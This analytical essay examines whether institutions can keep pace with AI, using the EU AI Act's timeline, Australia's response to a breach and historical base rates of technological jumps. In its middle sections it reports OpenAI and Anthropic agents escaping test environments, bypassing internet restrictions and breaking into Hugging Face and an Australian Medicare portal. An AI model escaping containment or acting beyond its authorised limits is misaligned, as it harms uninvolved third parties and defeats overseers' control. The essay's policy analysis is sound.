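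Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, disputes critics' frequent claim that ChatGPT, released on 30 November 2022, took the law's negotiators by surprise. He reports that the Future of Life Institute, his employer, was among those that pointed out the gap in the law's coverage of general-purpose AI in a public consultation in August 2021. That November Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate laws, suggested that general-purpose AI might need separate treatment. France and the Czech Republic developed the idea when they held the chair in 2022. According to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), the Czech draft went furthest and would have applied all the high-risk duties to general-purpose AI that might be put to high-risk uses.

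Uuk has a stake in this account, but the dates support it. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* shows that member governments adopted their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT came out, so they must have negotiated its provisions on general-purpose AI before the release. Those provisions settled very little. SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that some high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI, but a later act would specify how, after a consultation and an impact assessment. Dragos Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament, had argued before ChatGPT that the law must cover these models. Even he said the chatbot had revealed a "blind spot", according to Deccan Herald's *How nations are losing a global race to tackle AI's harms*. Officials knew about the gap but had not thought it urgent, so this was mainly an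 importance error.

In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed rules for the models themselves, whatever their use. Germany, France and Italy resisted, and on 10 November the negotiations deadlocked, as Bareis (2023) described shortly before the final round. The two sides reached an agreement a month later. Under the agreed text, providers of general-purpose models must document them, inform the developers who build on them, respect copyright and summarise the training data. Most open-source models have lighter requirements. Providers of the most capable models must also test them for dangers to society, protect them against attack and report serious incidents.

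| Step | Date | Time since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | April 2021 | 19 months before |
| Council's position | December 2022 | 6 days |
| Parliament's position | June 2023 | 6 months |
| Agreement between them | December 2023 | 12 months |
| Law in force | August 2024 | 20 months |
| Duties for new general-purpose models | August 2025 | 32 months |
| Commission can enforce those duties | August 2026 | 44 months |
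| Older general-purpose models must comply | August 2027 | 56 months |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | December 2027 | 60 months |

EU negotiators agreed on new rules only a year after ChatGPT's release, but enforcement began 32 months later, after formal adoption and waiting periods that the negotiators had chosen. Some of that time was useful, because nearly a thousand companies, researchers and other interested parties helped draft a code of practice. The code contains the detailed expectations, and the EU can revise it without reopening the law. However, the duties applied for a year before the Commission could investigate or fine anyone (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up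 to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover.

The first working demonstration was GPT-3, not ChatGPT, and the EU's response came a little over six years after GPT-3's release. That is about half the time between the Trinity test and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency, so the EU was fairly quick. But the technology changed enormously in those years, with METR's 50 percent time horizon growing roughly 180-fold between March 2023 and February 2026 alone. The Commission began enforcing the rules on models very different from those the negotiators had known.

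The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were in the original 2021 proposal but will be the last to apply. Those for stand-alone systems, such as ones that screen job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the deadline. It moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. CMS, a law firm, attributes the delay to late technical standards and guidance and to slow progress in setting up national authorities. Many of the standards were still unfinished in July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Lawmakers had known since 2021 which uses they wanted to regulate, so a sudden change in the technology cannot explain the delay.

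The EU can also act quickly when a rule needs little preparation. On 7 May 2026 negotiators agreed to add a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began to apply on 2 December, less than seven months later. By then the Commission had published only draft guidelines on what the ban covers. The ban could start without final guidelines because most companies can obey it by not offering the product, whereas a duty to test a hiring system for safety means little until someone defines an adequate test.

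### The first months of EU enforcement

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, employs more than 125 people, according to Uuk. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that does the technical work of evaluating models at 36. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes an outside report that judged the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A panel of 60 independent experts also advises the office.

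The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The best-known victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's agents attacked it in July.

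In December the Commission said it had only asked for information and was still assessing the replies, though some Italian coverage had called these requests an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings that month or in January. If they are right, the EU will have opened its first cases about five or six months after the attack on Hugging Face, much sooner than it could have if it had still needed to write the law.

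However, the incidents exposed another gap. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the EU market and exempts research, and these models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some lawyers therefore think the law does not apply. A Commission official answered that the EU would not apply it during testing, but that it does apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official's reading is sensible as policy, since it makes little difference to a victim whether the model that broke in was on sale. A court may still reject it because it stretches a law written for products. The drafters had assumed in 2021 that the danger lay in particular uses. The negotiators corrected this in 2023, but assumed that the danger would begin when a company released a model.

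### Cyber capability from February to September 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures time horizons for hacking tasks, much as METR does for a wider range of work. It first estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months, and later cut the estimate to 4.7 months. By May 2026, the newest models had exceeded that trend as well.

If the length of task doubles every eight months, as first estimated, it grows 8-fold in two years. At the revised rate of a doubling every 4.7 months, it grows 34-fold. An official who wrote a two-year plan for defences using the first estimate would have prepared for about a quarter of the growth that the second implied.

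OpenAI rates the danger of its own models on a scale it calls the Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 edition, a model rated "High" for cybersecurity removes some of the main obstacles to large-scale cyberattacks. One rated "Critical" could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI first treated a model as High on 5 February 2026, as a precaution, and named its first Critical model, GPT-6 Astra, less than seven months later, on 1 September.

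Australia's official response in that period was mostly advice. On 30 April, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) told organisations that ordinary defences still worked. The model it discussed often failed to make progress without human help when a network was divided into segments. But the centre also noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single Firefox release, about ten times as many as earlier AI-assisted efforts had found.

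On 11 June the Department of Home Affairs' *Securing our future* (2026) announced the next phase of Australia's national cyber strategy, citing "rapid jumps in capability" through AI and other technologies. On 22 June the *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026), from Australia's signals intelligence agency, ASD, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in "months, not years". (The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.) iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* reported that separate advice to government departments, under the Protective Security Policy Framework, predicted a "vulnerability storm" and warned that the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use by attackers was shrinking from days to hours.

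These warnings were accurate and early, so the officials who wrote them did not underestimate the technology. But nobody in the Australian government knew that an OpenAI agent had entered one of its systems eight days after the June strategy and three days before the Five Eyes statement.

OpenAI imposed tighter limits as its models improved. The public version of Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full abilities. These limits reduce the danger from customers, but an agent can do harm before release, while the company is still training or testing it.

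### The breach of an Australian government portal

An internal OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, in the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached personal information or patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the direct consequences minor. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes how long the news took to spread, based on emails and messages that the government had to give parliament.

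| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| From the email to the Prime Minister's office | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, possibly a little earlier, so the first figure is a maximum and the second a minimum. The first stage was the longest because nobody noticed the breach until OpenAI searched its old training and test runs after the attack on Hugging Face. When Stan wrote in late July, the Australian breach was more than five weeks old but still undiscovered, so Stan could describe the Hugging Face attack as the first documented case of an agent escaping a test environment and attacking another company's live systems. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer,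 agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

In the second stage, the company chose to wait because, Kwon said, it wanted to understand more of the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he explained that it had also thought of the breach as a technical matter to raise with technical staff. The company sent its notice to an address where members of the public report security flaws, and agency staff saw it about 36 hours later. They did not confirm the flaw until 15 September, and the news reached the Prime Minister's office four days later. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon's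 conclusion that it is "better to inform, even with partial information".

OpenAI quickly began monitoring training and tests in real time, with an alarm for unexpected contact with the internet. When another breach affected New South Wales around the end of September, the company reported it within 48 hours. By October it had notified more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. One prompt report to New South Wales is little evidence that the new system is reliable, but it shows that most of the 83 days between the June breach and the email could have been avoided.

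New laws will take longer. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reported that Australia would require companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit. The review also suggested a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

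The Australian government also plans a regulator with the power to impose large penalties, but it does not plan to introduce the bill until 2027. OpenAI has said that it would welcome compulsory reporting. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The small size of the EU's evaluation unit suggests that this is a serious problem, since training staff takes longer than passing a law to create a regulator.

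### Companies' own rules

AI companies can change their rules without a parliament's approval, which also makes the rules easy to weaken. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures were inadequate. In February 2026, just as models were becoming more dangerous, it replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

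Anthropic's reason has some merit, because if one careful company stops while the others continue, its rivals build the most advanced models and the world may be no safer. But most companies in a close race have no significant lead, so the new condition excuses them from pausing when a pledge to pause would matter most.

Both companies nevertheless stopped some of their work that summer because of what their models had done. OpenAI learned on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. It then halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

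On 20 September another OpenAI agent bypassed its internet restrictions. By 25 September the company had said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

The pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work within days or weeks despite strong commercial pressure, but they came after the damage. A rule like Anthropic's old pledge would have required the company to stop when it could not show that its safeguards were good enough, before anyone outside noticed a failure.

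On 29 September President Donald Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord came 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, which is very fast for an agreement between a government and a whole industry, but nobody can enforce it in court. Illinois law will require audits, but only from 2028. In these cases the quick measures were mostly voluntary, and the binding ones took years unless a law already existed.

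### Whether institutions will have time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think institutions will have time to adapt. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes inventing a method, turning it into products, and diffusion, in which people start using those products. They argue that a general-purpose technology changes society mainly through diffusion, which can go no faster than people and organisations change their habits. Electric power took about forty years to make factories much more productive, because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it.

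They expect AI to spread even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous, partly because regulation already restricts its use there. They also expect that companies can keep capable systems under control with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They therefore think governments should make society more resilient, collect better evidence and avoid drastic measures against speculative dangers.

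William MacAskill, a philosopher, and Fin Moorhouse, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, expect much less time. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also published in 2025, they argue that AI will soon be able to do much of the world's research. They estimate that the amount of thinking AI systems do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the amount people do. Once AI matches human researchers, they think it could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

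If change came ten times as fast, human institutions would not speed up to match. The 80 months between the discovery of fission and Hiroshima would shrink to eight, and the 44 months that the EU needed after ChatGPT would contain as much change as nearly 37 years used to. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that some preparation has to happen in advance, because a government could not catch up later.

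The postponement of the EU's high-risk duties is a smaller problem if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, because it affects uses such as hiring, medical devices and the courts, where they expect AI to spread slowly. Existing product law already covers some of these uses. The Australian advice from April is also consistent with their view that ordinary security measures still work, and the Medicare breach did little damage.

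But slow diffusion did not protect the Australian government or Hugging Face. Neither had adopted the agents that broke in, and the models were not on sale. A model that can act on the internet can harm people who have never used it, so slow adoption in hospitals or factories gives those people no extra time. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that these were failures of the containment and monitoring they recommend, and that OpenAI improved both within months. That reply defends their advice better than their expectation, because a leading company had not applied these ordinary precautions well enough to a system it knew was capable.

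MacAskill and Moorhouse can cite the seven months between OpenAI's High and Critical ratings. The EU took longer than that just to postpone a deadline, which was proposed in November 2025 and became law in July 2026. AISI's revised estimate also supports them, because officials who specialised in measuring the change had still underestimated its speed. So does Anthropic's new policy, since competition led the company to give up a precaution as it was becoming more relevant.

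This evidence doesn't show that AI is compressing decades of general progress into years, because hacking is only one skill, and it suits AI unusually well since a computer can check at once whether an attack has worked. Some institutions have sped up. OpenAI cut its reporting time from months to two days, and the EU banned a harmful use in seven months. Institutions are still slow to write technical standards, pass new laws and hire people who can test models.

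Compulsory incident reporting would be useful on either view. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to gather evidence about failures, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want them to prepare early, which requires learning about failures quickly. The EU already requires reports of serious incidents for the most capable models on its market, although lawyers dispute whether that duty covers models still in testing. Australia will not have a similar duty before 2027.

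## How often large technological jumps happen

How much time institutions have to respond to a technology depends partly on whether it improves steadily or in large jumps. Flight, the atomic bomb and the missile can't show which is more common, because people remember them for being dramatic. Finding out requires counting jumps across many technologies, including dull ones, as Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts did between 2015 and 2021. They found that large jumps on any one measure are uncommon in a given decade but not extremely rare over a long history.

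### How AI Impacts made its count

The group gathered about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped by asking friends and readers, offering a cash reward, and searching Google Images for graphs that rose abruptly. For each suggestion, it looked for a measure with recorded progress, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day. It excluded measures that nobody cares about, like the number of live fish in Times Square, and measures that someone could construct just to contain a jump. The group never fully investigated about fifty of the suggestions, many for lack of data. The final collection has 38 trends in 21 areas.

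The researchers measured each jump in years, as with explosives and missiles, so a field that stood still for a century and then caught up did not count as having jumped. After one jump, they still compared the next record with the old, slow trend. They adopted a faster trend only after two jumps in a row. This probably helps explain why the second telegraph cable across the Atlantic counts as a jump of 1,335 years, although the first had worked eight years earlier.

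Finally, a researcher judged whether each jump was robust, meaning clearly off the earlier trend. For example, the number of books produced in Western Europe is known only for intervals of fifty or a hundred years, and the figures are noisy. Grace thinks it unsurprising that such a series is sometimes a century ahead of the best-fitting curve, so the jump that followed the printing press was not judged robust. Columbus's second voyage was not judged robust either, although it counts as 1,465 years of progress in crossing the Atlantic under this method. These judgements are subjective, but Grace would be surprised if better data added more than three events to the ten judged robust, or removed more than three.

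| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | speed of crossing | 351 |
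| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | length of bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | critical temperature | 140 |

Four of the ten events involved getting something across the Atlantic faster, so a different choice of measures would have produced a noticeably different list. Some events count more than once, so the ten events account for 14 jumps in 12 trends. The Pyramid of Djoser, for instance, set records on three overlapping measures of height.

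### From the count to a base rate

Those 12 trends are 32 percent of the 38. AI Impacts also reports that each trend had on average 0.001 large robust jumps a year. It found that only 1.4 percent of new records were jumps of this kind, but because the jumps were so big, they made up 14 percent of a trend's total progress.

If the chance of a jump is 0.001 in each year, the chance of at least one in a century is

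1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or nearly 10 percent. For a single decade it is only 1 percent. The result depends heavily on how one averages, as the next table shows.

| Yearly rate per trend | Basis | Chance in 10 years | Chance in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | all years of all trends pooled | 0.2% | 2% |
| 0.1% | average of the trends' own rates | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2% | the same, only trends that jumped | 2% | 18% |

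Pooling gives a lower rate because a few trends go back thousands of years, and most of those years are badly documented. Suppose one trend covers 50 years and another covers 5,000, and each has one jump. Their separate rates are 2 percent and 0.02 percent a year, which average about 1 percent. Pooled, they have two jumps in 5,050 years, or 0.04 percent a year. Both averages are valid, but the thousands of years before 1800 are a poor guide to a modern technology, since most of the jumps that AI Impacts found came after that date.

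All these rates apply to a single measure. A government usually worries about a jump on any measure that matters, and there may be many such measures. With twenty independent measures and a yearly rate of 0.1 percent for each, the chance that at least one jumps within ten years is about 18 percent. Real measures tend to move together, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be well above the 1 percent chance for a single measure.

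More fast progress may also follow a jump. Grace noticed that 15 of the trends changed their rate of progress sharply at least once, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. The maximum intensity of artificial light grew by about half a percent a year until around the time of a jump in 1943, then by an average of 90 percent a year for the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers.

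Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. A forecaster who has just seen a jump also needs to know how often a jump brings a lasting change of pace. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, so at least six had jumps without any sharp change in pace. After Djoser's pyramid, the Egyptians broke the height record four more times in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

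### Suspected jumps and secondary features

The 32 percent cannot be a fair estimate for technologies in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that somebody already suspected of containing a jump. The group calls its figures a loose upper bound. It also followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps, which would make the estimate too low, but this error is smaller.

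How often jumps appear also depends on the kind of measure. AI Impacts separated features, which are desirable but not the main point of a product (such as a ship's size), from measures close to the product's purpose (such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day with a cotton gin). The counts below include jumps that are not robust.

| Type of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10+ years per trend | Trends with a jump of 100+ years |
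|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 1.0 | 3 |
| Overall performance of products | 6 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Everything else | 8 | 0.6 | 1 |

Six performance trends are too few to establish a rule, and jumps in features are easier to find because features are easier to measure. But it makes sense that jumps would be more common in features than in performance. Many people are always trying to improve what customers pay for, and they tend to use up the available improvements as they go. A feature that few people have tried to maximise can jump as soon as somebody tries.

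### The *Great Eastern* and the choice of curve

The *Great Eastern* is the clearest example of someone pushing a feature to an extreme. The British engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the ship to carry passengers to the Far East. At its launch in 1858, it had about six times the volume of any other ship afloat. There was never enough demand to fill its holds, and it ran at a loss for years. In 1864 its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

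AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) measures the *Great Eastern*'s jump in size against the largest warships of the Royal Navy, because no long record exists for ships in general. If warships grew exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of its time by tonnage, an old measure of capacity calculated from a ship's length and width. This figure depends on where the exponential starts, and a curve through only the record warships of 1804 and 1852 gives about 210 years.

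Warships actually grew faster than exponentially. AI Impacts found that a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up towards infinity at a fixed date, fits them well. With rounded constants, it is

tonnage ≈ 10,000 / ∛(1869 − year).

| Year | Ship | Actual tonnage | Tonnage from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1756 | *Royal George* | 2,047 | 2,070 |
| 1804 | *Hibernia* | 2,530 | 2,490 |
| 1852 | *Duke of Wellington* | 3,759 | 3,890 |
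| 1858 | *Great Eastern* | 22,990 | 4,500 |

On this curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 years early, or 13 if one uses the ship's weight. The small number is misleading because the formula predicts infinitely large ships in 1869, so even a ship a hundred times the size of Brunel's could not have been more than 11 years early in 1858.

The later history of shipping is a better test because it doesn't require fitting a curve. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who measured the ship independently in *Discontinuous Progress*, put the jump at about 40 years. In his data, other ships took 41 years to exceed its length. That makes the ship a moderate discontinuity rather than a large one. Both the exponential and the hyperbola would have given a shipbuilder in 1858 a misleading forecast.

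### Sempere's fifty technologies

Sempere also tried to avoid choosing technologies because they had jumped. He took 50 from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, read the Wikipedia articles on most of them, and judged whether each had jumped. He decided that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the list. He assumed, without checking, that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the share to 8 percent.

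He then calculated that, for the 12 technologies except printing, the first big jump came on average 88 years after 1750 or after the technology began, whichever was later. That is about a 1 percent chance a year, but only for technologies that jump at some point, which nobody can identify in advance. Multiplying by the roughly 10 percent chance that a technology ever makes a large robust jump gives 0.1 percent a year for an arbitrary technology.

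This is the same as AI Impacts' average, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. AI Impacts' figure comes from measured records that researchers picked because they might contain jumps, while Sempere's depends on a guess that closer study would confirm a third of his jumps. His sample is not random either, since a technology that changed the world suddenly is more likely to be on a Wikipedia list. He also acknowledged that a person interested in jumps might see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's judgements.

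Sempere counted transistors as a big jump because the type now used in computer chips, invented in 1959, turned out to be much easier to miniaturise than its predecessor. Readers replied that this type was slower and less reliable at first, and that computing power per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate around that time. Both descriptions are accurate, but Sempere was judging what the invention eventually made possible, while his critics were looking at the trend in computing power per dollar.

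A member of the AI Impacts team raised another concern, that some categories are much broader than others. Robotics, for example, covers many inventions, while condoms are a single product. A broad field can easily contain a jump even if jumps are rare in individual technologies. To check this, Sempere sorted his list by breadth and found big jumps in 24 percent of both the broad and the narrow categories. Only medium-sized jumps were more common in the broad categories, at 29 percent compared with 10 percent in the narrow ones. With 50 technologies, the test could have detected only a large difference.

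Timing also matters when applying either rate to AI. Another reader accepted 24 percent as a reasonable chance that a field jumps at some point in its history, but thought the chance of a jump just as AI reaches human-level ability must be far lower. He added that many people already work on AI, so they have probably found most of the easy improvements.

### What managers mean by a discontinuity

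Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson had used the word differently in 1986, calling a breakthrough discontinuous if it sharply improved what an industry could offer for a given price. Their article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, which AcaWiki calls groundbreaking, covered cement, airlines and minicomputers. It distinguished breakthroughs that made existing firms' skills more valuable from those that made those skills obsolete. Newcomers to the industry tended to introduce the second kind.

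An annual rate of jumps from this work would not be comparable with AI Impacts' figures, because Tushman and Anderson did not require a jump to equal a fixed number of years of progress. Their definition is closer to a judgement of importance. A modest technical advance that ruins half the firms in an industry would interest them more than an unprofitable ship that represents 400 years of progress in ship size.

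In a follow-up on cement, glass and minicomputers, Anderson and Tushman found that a breakthrough usually began a period in which rival designs competed until one became standard. The original form of the breakthrough never became the standard. Most of the technical progress in the three industries happened during these periods. This fits Grace's observation that jumps often come with a faster rate of progress, and suggests that the years after a breakthrough can matter more than the breakthrough itself.

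### Why jumps happen

The ten large robust jumps have several causes, and some of them are foreseeable. Nuclear weapons and YBCO depended on physical effects that nobody had known about a few years earlier. But new physics does not always produce a jump. Grace looked at a list of about 70 basic discoveries of similar standing from the twentieth century, and few seem to have led immediately to a new capability.

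Thresholds caused the jumps in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. Passenger liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a converted bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in June 1919. They took about 16 hours and averaged around 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had gradually become faster over sixteen years, but their speed did not affect the Atlantic record until one had enough range to cross. The date also depended on the Daily Mail, which had offered a large prize for the crossing but suspended it during the war.

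A telegraph cable has an even sharper threshold, since it carries nothing until it reaches the other side. In 1865 a cable snapped after a ship had laid more than a thousand miles of it, and the end was lost. The first cable to work, in 1858, had lasted about a month. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for any message longer than about 1,400 words. The jump of 2,085 years therefore applies only to short messages.

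Other jumps happened because someone spent much more than before, or gave up qualities that earlier builders had wanted. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research. The Paris Gun fired shells into the city from 75 miles away, but it was inaccurate, carried a small charge and wore out its barrel quickly. The Germans wanted to frighten Parisians, and Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. The George Washington Bridge met strong demand, becoming the world's busiest crossing for motor vehicles, and drew on a new theory that a long deck could be much thinner than engineers had thought.

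These causes differ in how much warning they give. A forecaster can watch the range of aeroplanes approach the width of an ocean, and can often see a budget grow. Forecasters get hardly any warning before a new physical effect is discovered, although the discovery may come years before a useful device.

### Whether a smooth curve gives anyone time

One critic of this research argues that a smooth curve on a graph is almost useless for judging risk, because with enough hindsight and variables, a researcher can nearly always find some measure that rose smoothly. Coronavirus cases followed a smooth curve in early 2020, but most governments experienced the pandemic as sudden. European ships improved gradually for centuries, but for the Aztecs their arrival was sudden. The critic would instead ask whether the effects arrived faster than other groups could notice them and decide what to do.

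Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away like this. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, each a little better than the last, but he still counted it as a jump because progress was so quick and German submarines became much less effective. This defends his list, but the objection is still a good reason not to use either count to judge how ready institutions will be. A discontinuity is measured against past progress, while an institution's readiness depends on how quickly it can respond, so a technology that doubles every few months can overwhelm a slow regulator even if it stays on trend.

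Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the risks of advanced AI, have argued over what past technologies imply about its arrival. Yudkowsky had already debated the subject in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a 2018 essay, Christiano argued that very powerful AI would transform the world before incredibly powerful AI arrived. He predicted that world output would double over some four-year period (growth of about 19 percent a year) before it first doubled in a single year.

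In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies that every invention has precursors, but they need not have much effect. He points out that the first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. The Wright brothers had built earlier machines, but none that flew at a fifth of the speed. He expects people to look back on AI and find the systems that came just before it, but argues that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways."

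Flight is a poor precedent for his view. The Wrights' 1902 glider had carried a man farther than their first powered flight did, and their 1903 aeroplane had little practical effect for years. A reader of Sempere's list added that few people were working on flight, so a sudden success was less surprising than it would be in a crowded field.

The atomic bomb supports Yudkowsky better, because the first one was already a decisive weapon. An AI Impacts researcher considers it the clearest exception to the common pattern that an invention's first version barely works. He thinks the Manhattan Project skipped that stage because the war was urgent and fissile material was too scarce to waste on a weak bomb. A commenter replied that physics would have prevented a small bomb anyway, since nothing explodes below the critical mass. Either explanation makes the bomb a special case, and whether AI resembles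 it depends on whether AI has a similar threshold. Companies have been able to sell AI models at many levels of ability, which is more like the history of aeroplanes, though there could still be a threshold at a higher level.

Yudkowsky's main reason to expect a large jump in AI is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but far less than a tenth of our effect on the world. Christiano explains this by saying that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are. He argues that qualities nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly, but those that people work on directly tend to improve steadily. AI Impacts' comparison of features with overall performance supports him, though it covers only six performance trends. Yudkowsky objects that this explains why AI might develop differently from human brains but doesn't show that it will. He thinks the human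 case proves that a small change in design can produce a very wide range of new abilities.

Defenders of the gradual view also appeal to the base rate. They argue that the reasons for expecting a sudden breakthrough in AI apply equally to solar panels, rockets and computer chips, so the history of those technologies should contain many such breakthroughs. AI Impacts' estimate that 14 percent of progress came from large jumps partly answers this argument, because that share is significant even though most progress came in smaller steps. Christiano, the leading gradualist in this dispute, gave about a 30 percent chance that world output would double within one year without first doubling over four. That is far above the 1 percent chance of a large jump per decade that the average trend suggests, so even he does not treat AI as a typical technology.

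## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Counting large jumps shows how technologies have progressed, but not how well people predicted that progress. Newcomb underestimated the prospects for flight, and Groves underestimated the Soviet bomb program, but famous mistakes are subject to the same selection effect as famous inventions. To judge whether experts generally underestimate progress, researchers have to score whole sets of forecasts.

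A forecast is too early if the technology has not arrived by the predicted date, and too late if the technology arrives well before then.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his Hudson Institute colleague Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "good". Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 percent met this standard. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the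 worst-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, considered whether they meant that nearly all the innovations would arrive. He found a clue in a second list of 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If they thought everything on the main list was more likely than that, they gave each item a chance of over 83 percent. On that reading, they were far more overconfident than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who are right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they claim to be 90 percent sure.

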